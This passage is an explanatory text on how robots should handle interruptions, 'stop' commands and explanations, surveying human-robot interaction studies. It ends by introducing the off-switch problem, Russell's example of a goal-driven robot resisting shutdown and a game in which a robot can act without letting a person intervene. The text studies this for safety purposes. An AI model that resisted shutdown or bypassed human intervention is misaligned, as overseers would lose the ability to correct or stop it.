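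Whether a request for an explanation should halt the robot therefore depends on how much the robot will make permanent in the next few seconds. A task with terrible possible consequences may have long stretches in which nothing irreversible happens, while a task that looks harmless may include a step that does permanent harm.

### What a pause costs

Pausing can create a danger. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) notes that a robot holding an unstable object may need to reach a safe checkpoint before it speaks. The reply it gets must still fit the situation when it resumes. If the owner moves a trivet while they talk, a robot that resumes from memory could set a hot pan on bare wood, so it should look again before it moves.

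The most detailed list of when a robot can safely halt comes from *CIRRA*, the household system that fits new instructions into a running task. The paper gives each skill of a Unitree G1 humanoid one of three labels. Seven of the nine skills are shown here.

| Skill | When the robot may halt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a table | Any time | Walking can stop at any moment |
| Put a block into a basket | Any time | Halting does no harm |
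| Swap the items on two plates | At a safe point | Each item is stable once it is on a plate |
| Put a block into a drawer | At a safe point | The robot can stop after opening, placing or closing |
| Stack cubes | At a safe point | Each cube is stable once released |
| Insert a ball into a hand-held can | Only when finished | Letting go would drop the ball or the can |
| Hang a roll of tape on a rack | Only when finished | The robot is holding the roll in line with a peg |

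Of the nine skills, the robot can halt three at any time, four at certain points, and two only at the end. So even in simple tabletop tasks, pausing immediately is usually not safe. The labels also depend only on the skill, not on the situation. Walking is labeled safe to halt at any time, which is reasonable for a robot carrying a cube, but a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a pan of hot oil could splash someone.

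Some robots can already talk while they work, so the unstated premise that a robot has to stop to answer is not always true.

### Four precedence rules

A designer could choose from at least four rules for a robot that is asked to explain itself. The robot could always pause, finish the task before answering, answer while acting, or continue only until the next irreversible step or safe stopping point.

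| Case | Always pause | Finish, then answer | Answer while acting | Continue to the next irreversible step or safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan in mid-air | Holds the pan in the air, perhaps near the person asking | Puts the pan where it planned, even if that surface will burn | Explains on the way, but may set the pan down before the person can object | Sets the pan on the nearest heatproof surface, then explains |
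| Car in an intersection | Blocks traffic | Explains the turn at the end of the trip | Explains during the turn | Clears the intersection first and pulls over if necessary |
| Urgent medicine delivery | Delays the dose | Explains after the patient has taken it | Explains on the way | Explains on arrival, before handing over the dose |
| Passer-by who keeps asking | May never finish | Finishes, though the passer-by may have left | Keeps working and keeps talking | Keeps stopping, unless repeated questions count for less |
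| Two people who disagree | Favors the one who wants to wait | Favors the one who wants to continue | Lets both hear the reason, but carries on | Keeps both outcomes possible for as long as it can |

The easiest rule to build is that the robot always pauses when someone asks for an explanation. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier system for CoBot, a mobile service robot, in which a person stopped the robot and then spoke to it to ask what it was doing, cancel the task, or give it a new one to do immediately or later. Pausing is sensible for a robot that can stand safely in a corridor, but it lets any passer-by hold up the robot for as long as they like.

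It is acceptable for a robot to finish a short task before explaining itself if the person is merely curious. But if the person asked because they object to what the robot is doing, an explanation after the task comes too late to help.

Baumann and Lindner, in *Towards a Social Robot that Incrementally Justifies Personal-Space Intrusion*, describe a hospital robot that explains itself without stopping. When it has to pass very close to someone in a hallway, it says that it urgently needs to pass to rescue a patient in the other corridor. If the person steps aside early, it leaves out the part about the patient and says thank you. Viewers of simulated encounters rated the robot as more polite when it gave a reason than when it passed in silence. They found it less natural when it recited the whole explanation after the person had already moved.

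For a medicine delivery, combining the last two rules would be better than using either alone. A nurse who asks, "Why are you taking him that?" may know that the patient is allergic to the medicine. The robot can explain while it travels down the hallway, since it can still turn back, but it should let the nurse respond before it hands the medicine over, since a dose can't be undone once the patient has taken it.

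Disagreements between people are harder to handle because none of the rules determines whose wishes count. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test of how robots handle live conversation, includes an example in which a robot is partway through a joke when a listener asks for a space story instead. A second listener wants to hear the end of the joke first, and the first listener agrees. If they hadn't agreed, the robot would have needed to know who had the right to decide. In many tasks, waiting at a safe stopping point keeps both options open, but when a dose of medicine is urgent, a long wait effectively gives the person who objected what they wanted.

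In most of these cases, the robot does best to continue until the next irreversible step or safe stopping point. But this rule doesn't cover cases where the robot will do something irreversible before it can stop safely. Suppose the robot is tipping a large pot of boiling stock into the sink when the owner asks why. If it freezes, the pot may slip and scald someone. If it continues, the owner loses stock they may have wanted to keep. The robot has to weigh the risk of scalding someone against the loss of the stock.

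### A test for pausing

A simple test makes the comparison explicit. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any published system. The robot should pause if

chance that the asker will object × loss that it could no longer undo > cost of delay + risk of stopping

The loss includes only what the robot would make permanent before the person heard its reply and responded. The risk of stopping is the expected loss from any accident that stopping might cause.

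Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person will object, the loss from the delay is 2, and stopping is safe. If the robot is about to throw away an old receipt and the possible loss is 1, the expected loss from continuing is 0.1. This is less than 2, so the robot should carry on while it answers. If it is about to shred the only copy of a contract and the possible loss is 100, the expected loss is 10, so it should pause.

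Suppose the possible loss is still 100 but stopping has a risk of 50, as it might with the boiling pot. The right side rises to 52, so the robot shouldn't freeze. Instead of finishing the task, it should move to a position where it can stop safely, perhaps by tilting the pot upright and setting it on the stove, and then apply the test again. Once the risk of stopping is close to 0, the right side is about 2, which is 10% of 20, so the robot should pause if the stock left in the pot is still worth more than 20.

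The test also shows how likely an objection has to be before the robot should pause. With a possible loss of 100 and a delay penalty of 2, the robot should pause whenever the chance of an objection is above 2%, even if the person is almost certainly just curious. Adding a stopping risk of 50 raises the threshold to 52%.

For the passer-by, the chance of an objection should fall each time the robot answers and the person doesn't object. If that chance falls from 10% to 1%, avoiding a possible loss of 100 no longer justifies a loss of 2 from pausing. An owner who keeps asking "why" may be different, since repeated questions could mean the answers aren't satisfactory.

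The least supported number in the test is the chance that a why-question to a working robot is an objection, because no experiment described here measured it. The test also assumes that any objection would be correct and that pausing would prevent the whole loss. When a passer-by asks, the designer might count only objections that the robot ought to act on.

The robot also should not apply the test to a stop command. If the owner says "stop" while the robot is throwing away a receipt, the chance of an objection is 100%, but the loss of 1 is still smaller than the loss of 2 from the delay. Under the test, the robot would continue despite the owner's command. After a stop command, the robot should decide only how to stop safely.

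### What people mean by "stop"

Even "stop" has several meanings. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examined 132 uses of the word by people remotely directing a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building. They thought the robot was autonomous, but one experimenter interpreted their instructions and another drove the robot with a joystick.

| When the operator said "stop" | Uses | Typical purpose |
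|---|---|---|
| In a new instruction | 38 | To say where to halt, as in "stop at wall" |
| While clarifying an instruction | 9 | To answer a question, as in "until I tell you to stop" |
| While the robot was carrying out an instruction | 71 | To halt it, usually before giving a different instruction |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | To confirm that the action was over |

The counts are rough, because the researchers had to infer what the operators meant. In 12 of the 71 cases during a movement, the operator seemed to be correcting the instruction. In other settings, "stop" can mean to pause and resume later, or to never do something again, as in "stop kicking my chair."

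The paper lists seven possible responses to "stop". The robot might stop moving, halt the task and later do something unrelated, pause and resume, or resume with a change. It might also avoid repeating the action, ask for clarification, or ignore the word because it has already stopped. If the robot is moving when it hears a bare "stop", it should first come to a safe halt and then find out whether to resume, change or abandon the task.

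A robot that halts whenever it hears the word "stop" will sometimes halt by mistake. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that makes an emergency stop when it hears "STOP" and stays still until the user says "OKAY". The system detected both words reliably in tests with three people. But if it reacts to "stop" anywhere in a sentence, "Move to the shelf and stop there" would halt it before it moved. An unnecessary halt is a nuisance, but a much smaller problem than missing a real command to stop.

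The mistake would be more serious in one of *CIRRA*'s test cases, where the user says, "The garage door is closing on the car - stop it now!" The user wants the robot to stop the door, so a robot that froze would do the opposite of what was needed. A designer could use fixed code to respond to "stop" said on its own and let the language model interpret longer sentences.

Tests of stopping also have to check how quickly the system stops. For voice systems, *DuplexAct* (2026) requires the model to end its current turn and stay silent while the user is speaking, but sets no deadline, so a slow stop still passes. A robot arm needs a deadline because it could otherwise pass the test by stopping after the oil has left the bottle.

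In a case from *HODAgent* (2026), a humanoid robot is guiding a user to an entrance when the user tells it to stop immediately and wait until asked to continue. Two control systems got the robot to the entrance, but only one followed that instruction. A test that checked only whether the robot arrived would have passed both.

### Planning speech and movement together

All of these rules except always pausing require a robot to relate what it is saying to what it is doing. This is difficult if one program handles conversation and another handles movement. Threlkeld and Scheutz's 2019 workshop proposal, *Merging Representation and Management of Physical and Spoken Action*, suggests a single manager for both. Greeting someone and walking forward become goals in the same format, and each can have preconditions. For example, the area ahead must be safe before the robot walks.

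This design also helps the robot explain itself, because it can turn its scripts into ordinary language. If someone asks how it does a squat, it can reply that it bends its knees and then straightens them. If a precondition fails, the robot can report which one, for example by saying that it can't move forward because doing so isn't safe. The reason comes from the same record that controls the movement, which should make an invented explanation less likely.

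Threlkeld and Scheutz give an example of how a robot could separate speech from action. A robot is grading papers and reading the scores aloud to a professor when a student comes in. The professor tells it not to say scores while a student is present, so it keeps grading silently. In another example, "Can you walk forward?" is a question if the person has just said they want to ask about the robot's abilities, and a command if they have asked for a demonstration. Threlkeld and Scheutz describe these examples as goals they hadn't yet achieved.

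A designer could use the same idea to make the robot wait before an irreversible step. The action "pour" could have the precondition that nobody with a say in the matter is waiting for an answer. The robot would then explain itself while carrying the bottle to the sink, but it wouldn't pour until the owner had heard the explanation and had a moment to object.

*CIRRA* comes closer to a working version for new instructions. Besides asking for clarification, it can respond in three ways:

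- **Fuse** the request with the current task. If the robot is working in the bedroom and the owner wants the bedside lamp off too, it switches off the lamp while it is there.
- **Queue** the request for later, for example if the owner wants the garage door closed.
- **Preempt** the current task, as when the owner says, "Quick, I need my medicine right now!"

*CIRRA* chose the intended response in 74.2% of 120 written test cases, compared with 44.2% for the best system that rewrites the whole plan. Most of *CIRRA*'s errors came from the small language model that interpreted the instructions. With a larger model from the same family, it reached 91.6%.

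The developers ran 125 trials on the humanoid in which a new instruction arrived at different points during a task. *CIRRA* interrupted the current skill at the correct moment every time, while the best of the three alternatives averaged 51.6%. The comparison favors *CIRRA* because people had labeled each skill in advance and the alternatives did not use those labels. The result shows that a robot can reliably follow such labels, but not that it can work out for itself when halting is safe.

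The labels are also inflexible. In these trials, even an urgent instruction had to wait until the robot finished a skill that it couldn't interrupt. This is sensible if halting would make the robot drop something dangerous. But one of the written cases is "Grandpa slipped in the bathroom - go check on him now!" A robot inserting a ball into a can should drop the ball and go. The pause test would allow this, because it compares the risk of stopping with what is at stake.

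*CIRRA* also treats whatever the person says as a new task, so it has no response designed for "Why are you taking that one?" It would need another option, such as answering the question and delaying any irreversible step until the person responds.

### What interruptible actions do to task time

Interruptions can be less disruptive than the argument about pausing implies. In *Timing in Multimodal Turn-Taking Interactions* (2011), Chao and Thomaz reported an experiment in which 16 people each solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with Simon, a humanoid robot. The person and the robot moved five colored cups between three pegs, one at a time, and shared the space above the pegs.

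For half the participants, Simon always finished its movements and sentences. For the other half, it pulled back its arm and looked at the person if they were both reaching for the same peg. It also stopped speaking if the person did what it was asking before it finished.

| Average | Always finishes | Can break off |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve the puzzle | 4.56 min | 3.43 min |
| Moves by the robot | 13.25 | 8.75 |
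| Spoken requests by the robot | 7.25 | 3.5 |
| Agreement that there were awkward moments (1 to 7) | 5.50 | 3.75 |

Teams were about 25% faster when the robot gave way. To find out why, Chao and Thomaz simulated 200 users who varied in speed, accuracy, willingness to follow requests, and initiative (the share of time spent making moves). In the simulation, the robot's ability to break off had no significant effect on completion time by itself. But the real participants had shown more initiative when the robot gave way, spending 16.2% of the time making moves instead of 10.8%. Chao and Thomaz conclude that this greater initiative explains the improvement.

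The benefit of giving way depended on how well the person did the task compared with the robot, Simon. People moved the cups faster than Simon, although most were worse at planning ahead. Chao and Thomaz acknowledge that a faster or more skillful robot might lose time by giving way. The groups were also small, and Simon was making room for a hand rather than answering a question. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that every interruption slows the work down.

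### Robots that talk while they work

Until recently, robots that followed spoken instructions usually had to finish an action before they could process anything new. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running two copies of the same model on a humanoid. One copy controls the current task while the other listens. If a person asks a question, the listening copy answers it and the movement continues. If the person gives a new order, the listening copy halts the other, the robot reverses its recent movements to return to its starting position, and the listening copy then takes over.

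In 30 trials of each kind, the robot always stopped on command and always stopped talking when someone interrupted it. It switched tasks correctly in 93.3% of trials. In the others, the model treated the new order as conversation, so the robot replied but carried on with the old task. This is a bad failure for someone trying to prevent a mistake, because the reply suggests that the robot has understood.

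Thirty successes out of 30 are encouraging, but a robot that fails to stop up to about 10% of the time could get that result by luck. Liu and colleagues report how often the robot stopped but not how quickly. The robot's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, and an arm moving at 25 centimeters per second would travel more than half a meter in that time. An explanation given during a movement may therefore come too late for the person to object.

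A robot that waits until it has finished a task before answering may also fail to detect when it has finished, and so when to answer. In a separate test in *VITA-E*, the model correctly recognized that a task was complete only 60% of the time.

*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELLSA, a single model that processes sound and images and produces speech and movement in one-second steps. In simulated tasks, ELLSA always kept working when it heard a general question. When it heard an interrupting command, such as "Pause here," it stopped 94.3% of the time. It then announced that it had canceled the action, so it treated a request to pause as a request to cancel.

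Talking hardly affected ELLSA's success on shorter tasks, but it did affect longer ones:

| Measure | One thing at a time | Talking while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks with two consecutive parts | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Correct spoken answers on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test | 41.7% | 30.7% |

So answering while acting has a drawback too, and the pause test should take it into account. If talking makes the robot more likely to spill a hot pan, it should set the pan down before it explains, even if it can talk while carrying it. Liu and colleagues saw no such problem with *VITA-E*, perhaps because it has a separate copy of the model for each job, but they judged this by watching rather than by measuring task success. The questions put to ELLSA were mostly general knowledge, with some about where an object was, and explaining a decision could be more demanding.

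Both robots rely on a large model to recognize a stop command. ELLSA missed about one interruption in 18. A system can also fail before the speech reaches the model. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, a 35-second delay in the speech recognition service, probably due to a network error, made the robot miss five interruptions, all of them disruptive. A robot that can hurt someone therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on speech recognition or a language model, such as a button within the person's reach.

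## When people want a robot to explain itself

The kitchen robot can explain why it is taking a bottle before its owner asks. On its way to the sink, it could say, "This oil is past its date, so I'm going to pour it out." The owner could then object even if they hadn't been watching. But a robot that explained every cup it picked up would soon annoy people.

A robot has to decide whether to wait for a question before explaining itself, and whether to speak before or after it acts. Researchers use **proactive** and **reactive** for both choices, which can be confusing. In some experiments, a reactive robot explains itself only when asked. In others, it speaks without being asked, but only after something has gone wrong.

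### Situations that call for an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how each robot should communicate afterward. In four videos, the robot succeeded. The other twelve showed two examples each of a robot making an error, being unable to do something, being uncertain, acting suboptimally, breaking a social norm, and meeting unforeseen circumstances.

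For every type of situation except success, an explanation of why the robot behaved as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses. Other responses, such as apologizing or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between the responses people preferred and personal factors such as their general attitude toward robots. A designer would therefore probably gain more by making the robot recognize the situation than by giving it a profile of its owner.

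These ratings compare an explanation with other things the robot could say. They don't measure how many viewers would have wanted an explanation if nobody had raised the subject.

An experiment with a competitive board game fits the exception for success. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, people gave a simulated robot similar ratings for competence, intelligence, likeability and safety whether it explained its moves or only announced them.

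### The cup that was out of reach

Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021) studied one failure in more detail in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*. They showed 366 people a video in which someone tells a robot to hand over a cup slightly out of its reach. Viewers didn't know this. The robot did nothing, turned its head to the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm toward the cup. In half of the six versions, it also shook its head.

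Participants wanted a spoken explanation in all six versions, even though the gestures were supposed to show the problem. They wanted it on the spot and in the form a person would use. They preferred a concise summary and wanted the robot to answer only a few follow-up questions. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 months later with another 366 people, and all the main conclusions held.

Gestures alone could mislead viewers. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) reports that viewers took the headshake to mean that the robot was disobeying and found the purpose of the arm movement unclear.

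Han and Yanco also sorted participants' reasons for wanting an explanation, using a slightly larger count of 372 people. The most common reason, given by 26%, was that the failure didn't match what they had expected. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it. About 12% wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 6% wanted to correct their own behavior so that the robot could succeed. An explanation like "I can't reach the cup" would help with most of these, since the person could push the cup closer, but one like "I was unable to complete the handover" would help with almost none.

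### Surprise as a trigger

People may want an explanation when a robot does something they didn't expect, even if nothing has failed. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups, so the user expects it to go there first, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens it. This is sensible because the robot can't open the door while holding cups, but the user may not realize that.

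The researchers gave 33 students and academics a picture of a kitchen and written descriptions of up to six such scenarios. Participants rated their surprise at the robot's behavior from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

The paper interprets this as making people more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, which is different from the probability of a yes. If the model uses participants' ratings unchanged, it predicts that 42% of people want an explanation at a surprise level of 1, 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. The percentage rises steeply at first, then levels off because nearly everyone already wants an explanation.

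The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. Every scenario also contained an action the researchers expected to be surprising, so the 42% may not apply to routine work.

#### What the explanation should contain

Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. The wordings in this table are illustrations for the dishwasher case.

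| The explanation contains | Illustration | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I need to open it before I pick up the cups." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary later step | "... and then I'll go to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, my hands are empty ..." | 3.88 |
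| Many of its current intentions | "I intend to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them ..." | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | "I'm cleaning the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| Only the action | "I'm going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer concise explanations. In their results, one unnecessary step lowered an explanation's score by only about a third of a point, while leaving out the reason lowered it by almost three points. Making a robot's explanations as short as possible would therefore be a worse mistake than including an unnecessary step.

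Other researchers have found that people want a lot of detail if it is relevant. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants preferred a fuller explanation of unexpected behavior because it helped them better understand how the robot made decisions. *REX* (2024), which tested how household robots should explain a conflict between a user's request and the robot's rules, quotes a participant who got only a general answer: "my request conflicted with existing rules, but what rules?" When the explanation covered both the conflict and the robot's solution, 61% of participants indicated that the details gave them essential background.

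#### How a robot can predict surprise

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms for robots that keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and plans. The first decides when to explain:

1. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user would expect to come next. For "open the door", the set might include "go through the door".
2. When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through the plan one pair of consecutive actions at a time.
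3. If the second action in a pair isn't in the set for the first, the robot marks it for an explanation.
4. It then adds that action to the set, so it won't explain the same pair again.

If all the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. A designer can avoid this by filling in common pairs beforehand. The robot can also keep separate sets for different users, because the person who ordered the cleaning will expect the robot in the kitchen, but others in the house may not.

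The second algorithm selects the robot's explanation. It collects the conditions that led the robot to its current plan and to the larger plans that contain it, then finds the next action that would change one of those conditions. In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed and the action is opening its door, so the robot can explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open it.

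The method is simple enough to run on almost any robot with explicit plans, but it estimates surprise only from the order of the actions. Suppose the kitchen robot has explained once that it takes old bottles to the sink to empty them. If it stores this as "pick up a bottle, go to the sink", it won't mention the olive oil, although pouring out a nearly full bottle is much more surprising than rinsing an empty one. The method also assumes that the user heard and remembered the first explanation. The researchers ran the algorithms in a simulated household but haven't tested them with users.

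A robot could also look for signs that the person is surprised. Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that a system that relies on direct questions will miss many moments when an explanation is needed, and suggest detecting confusion or uncertainty as well. In *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), software users described what happens when they need an explanation. The sign they mentioned most was an interruption in their work, and the most common cause in the software was unusual behavior. A change in facial expression also seemed promising, though the researchers couldn't determine which expressions to look for.

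Such signs are easy to misinterpret. An owner staring at the robot may be puzzled about the oil, or may just be waiting to use the sink. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that tracks users' eyes, found that the same gaze pattern can come from confusion, checking, familiarity or tiredness. It recommends that the assistant treat its interpretation as a guess and confirm it with the user.

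### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared a robot that explains a failure afterward with one that announces a failure it predicts. Their robot, a one-armed Fetch, had to pick up a screw from a bin and place it in a caddy, a small tray for gearbox parts. An experimenter caused three kinds of failure by emptying the screw bin, moving it while the robot was looking for screws, or putting the caddy out of reach.

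The robot's program is a **behavior tree**, which divides a task into subgoals and individual actions. A plain behavior tree detects a problem only when an action fails, and it can report which action failed but not why. If the robot couldn't pick up a screw, for example, the screw may have been too far away or something may have blocked the camera, and each cause needs a different kind of help.

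To predict failures, the researchers added **assumption checkers**, steps in the tree that test whether the conditions an action depends on are true. One continuously checks that the robot is getting new camera images while it looks for a screw. Others run just before or just after an action. If a check fails during the search, the robot can retry that part of the task up to three times. The failed check also supplies the reason for the explanation, so the robot can report the problem before it attempts an action that probably won't work.

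In the study, 186 people each watched three videos, which together showed each kind of failure and each version of the robot once. The basic version said only, "I could not complete my task." The reactive version named the subgoal and the action that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The proactive version named the assumption that didn't hold and the subgoal the robot would therefore miss.

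| Measure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Helped me understand its failure" (1 to 7) | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Chose the right cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Chose the right cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
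| Chose the right cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Preferred this version | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

The proactive version did best on every measure, but it differed from the reactive version in two ways: the robot spoke earlier, and it gave the real cause. The higher share of correct answers about the cause probably comes mostly from the second difference, since the robot told viewers that the caddy was too far away.

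Even the ratings for timing seem to depend on what the robot says. The basic and reactive versions both spoke after the failure, yet people rated the reactive version significantly better for explaining at an appropriate time. To isolate timing, the researchers would have needed a robot that gave the same specific cause after the failure. The results support designing a robot to find out why it failed, regardless of when it speaks.

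Assumption checkers also have to be built in advance. In this system, people inserted them by hand, so the robot could predict only failures that somebody had thought of.

### Explaining an action before or after it happens

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing timing alone. In a driving simulator, 32 people rode in a self-driving car that took unexpected but reasonable actions, such as changing lanes to avoid a stopped truck. Each person took four drives. In one, the car gave no explanations. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third, it gave a similarly worded explanation within one second after acting. In the fourth, it asked for approval, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

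People trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. Average trust across the two drives with explanations wasn't significantly higher than in the drive without any, so explaining helped only when it came early enough. People gave the car lower trust ratings and considered it less intelligent when it asked permission than when it explained in advance. But when they ranked all four drives by trust, those two were about equal. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between any of the drives.

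This comparison is also imperfect, because the events differed. The car explained itself in advance for an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, and afterward for a stopped police car, a stopped truck and a road hazard. Some of the difference in trust could come from how alarming each event was.

An early explanation can also make things worse. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), Stange and Kopp had a social robot explain an undesirable behavior either before or after doing it. People found the behavior less desirable when the robot explained it first, although Stange and Kopp had expected the early explanation to help. People who heard the explanation first felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it. The findings about control and trust are weaker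 evidence than the main result because they come from exploratory analyses.

The results of the two experiments may be compatible. The car's passengers had no reason to object to slowing down for an oversized vehicle, so the warning only removed a surprise. If a robot announces something unwelcome and then does it anyway, the announcement makes clear that it acted deliberately and that nobody could prevent it. If this is right, a robot should explain an unwelcome action early only if the person can still stop it. Neither experiment tested early explanations of unwelcome actions that the person could stop, because the car asked permission only for reasonable actions.

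The person also needs enough time to respond. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) measured response times in a game where a short message told 17 players which color of coin to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the message, close to the 3 seconds that the researchers' model of attention had predicted.

The game had no robot, and a cue that names a color is closer to an instruction than to an explanation. Deciding whether "past its date" is a good reason to pour out olive oil should take longer, so a designer should treat 2.58 seconds as a minimum. In the earlier example of the walk to the sink, the owner had three seconds to object, which may be too short.

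### What people prefer and what helps them

Most of this evidence comes from people who watched or read about a robot rather than having one work for them. Three of the main studies used videos, and the one on surprise used a picture with written descriptions. *What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà) notes that most research in this area tests explanations in controlled settings, and that the explanations are often hand-picked by the researchers. A viewer who has just seen one failure and has nothing else to do will probably welcome an explanation more than an owner who is cooking dinner and has already heard 20.

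Results from video studies may still hold in person. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure Explanation During a Pick and Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld showed 24 people, in person, a robot that failed to move blocks and explained why using head movements, either alone or with arm movements, projected images or speech. People considered speech the most humanlike, and Ngo (2024) concludes that online and in-person studies can produce consistent results. This supports using videos to learn which explanations people prefer, but the explanations they prefer may not be useful.

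*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) measured performance as well as opinions. Sixty people each worked with a robot searching a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. The robot was really a trained researcher following a script. Participants watched its camera feed and marked victims, blocked routes and new openings on a map. When the robot left its planned route, it explained why without being asked in one group, only if asked in a second, and never in a third. A fourth group also got explanations only if they asked, but first had a training session that got them used to asking questions.

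The four groups didn't differ significantly in the share of victims they found, the accuracy of their maps, their workload or their trust in the robot. With only 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The explanations may also have added little because the camera feed often showed why the robot had changed its route. A robot's owner is in a similar position when they can see the reason, such as a chair blocking the way.

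The paper still recommends a moderate number of explanations, because teams with a moderate number tended to do better. This is a correlation across teams, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the better results.

In the pilot tests, most participants never asked the robot for information when they had to take the initiative. The training session got people to ask more questions, but these were mainly about the robot's location and progress. If people behave similarly in a real kitchen, a designer can't assume that an owner who says nothing understands what the robot is doing.

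People can think more highly of a robot that helps them less. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that offered help either proactively or reactively. Participants with experience of robots solved the third puzzle in less than half the time with the proactive robot, yet they rated the reactive one as more intelligent (3.70 against 2.95). Those without experience considered the proactive robot more competent. A designer who relied only on the experienced participants' ratings would have chosen the robot they worked more slowly with. These are results for subgroups, and the robot was giving help rather than explaining itself.

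When researchers ask for ratings also matters. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot had explained. A questionnaire given right after the refusal would not have shown this benefit. In most of the video studies, participants answered questions right after each clip, so those studies could have missed gradual benefits like this one and the annoyance that builds up over weeks.

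### Volunteering an explanation or waiting for a question

A robot that waits for a question risks leaving a puzzled person without an answer. A robot that volunteers an explanation risks annoying someone who didn't need it. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, compares the two. The robot should volunteer an explanation if

chance that the person is puzzled × chance that they won't ask in time × loss if they don't find out > chance that they aren't puzzled × annoyance of a needless explanation

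Suppose there is a 60% chance that a puzzled owner won't ask in time, the loss if they don't find out is 5, and the annoyance of an unneeded explanation is 1. For the olive oil, the owner has a 50% chance of being puzzled. The expected loss from staying silent is 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5 and the expected annoyance from explaining is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot should explain. For an empty bottle, the chance of being puzzled is only 5%. The expected loss falls to 0.15 and the expected annoyance rises to 0.95, so the robot should work in silence and answer if the owner asks.

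With these numbers, the robot should speak up when there is more than a 25% chance that the owner is puzzled. If the loss is 50 instead of 5, because the robot is about to destroy something irreplaceable, the threshold falls to about 3%. If puzzled people always asked in time, the left side would be zero and the robot would never need to volunteer anything, but the pilot tests in Minecraft suggest that this is unrealistic.

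Nobody has measured these quantities for a household robot, and the annoyance of a needless explanation is the hardest to estimate from short experiments. That annoyance should also grow with repetition, which is a reason to explain a type of action once and then again only when something about it changes. The case for volunteering an explanation is much stronger after a failure or a refusal, because the person very likely wants a reason and the robot has already interrupted the task.

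When the robot expects to surprise its owner, it should also consider whether it has misunderstood the instruction. If someone who said "throw out the old bottles" would be surprised to see the robot pour out a nearly full bottle of oil, they may not have meant that bottle. If the robot only explains, "It's past its date, so I'm going to pour it out", the owner has a few seconds to notice the mistake and object. If the owner is in another room or on the phone, the robot should put the bottle aside and ask what the owner meant by "old".

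## Why a robot might leave the decision to a person

If the robot puts the olive oil aside and asks, its owner can say no and stop it from doing what it had planned. A robot designed to achieve a goal therefore seems to have a reason not to ask, and may even have a reason to keep people away from its off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do "if you're dead". Such a robot would resist shutdown even if it had no survival instinct, because it has to stay on to get the coffee.

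In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple game to work out when a robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

### The off-switch game

The game has one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly how good the action would be for them. Call that value U, which can be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

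- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

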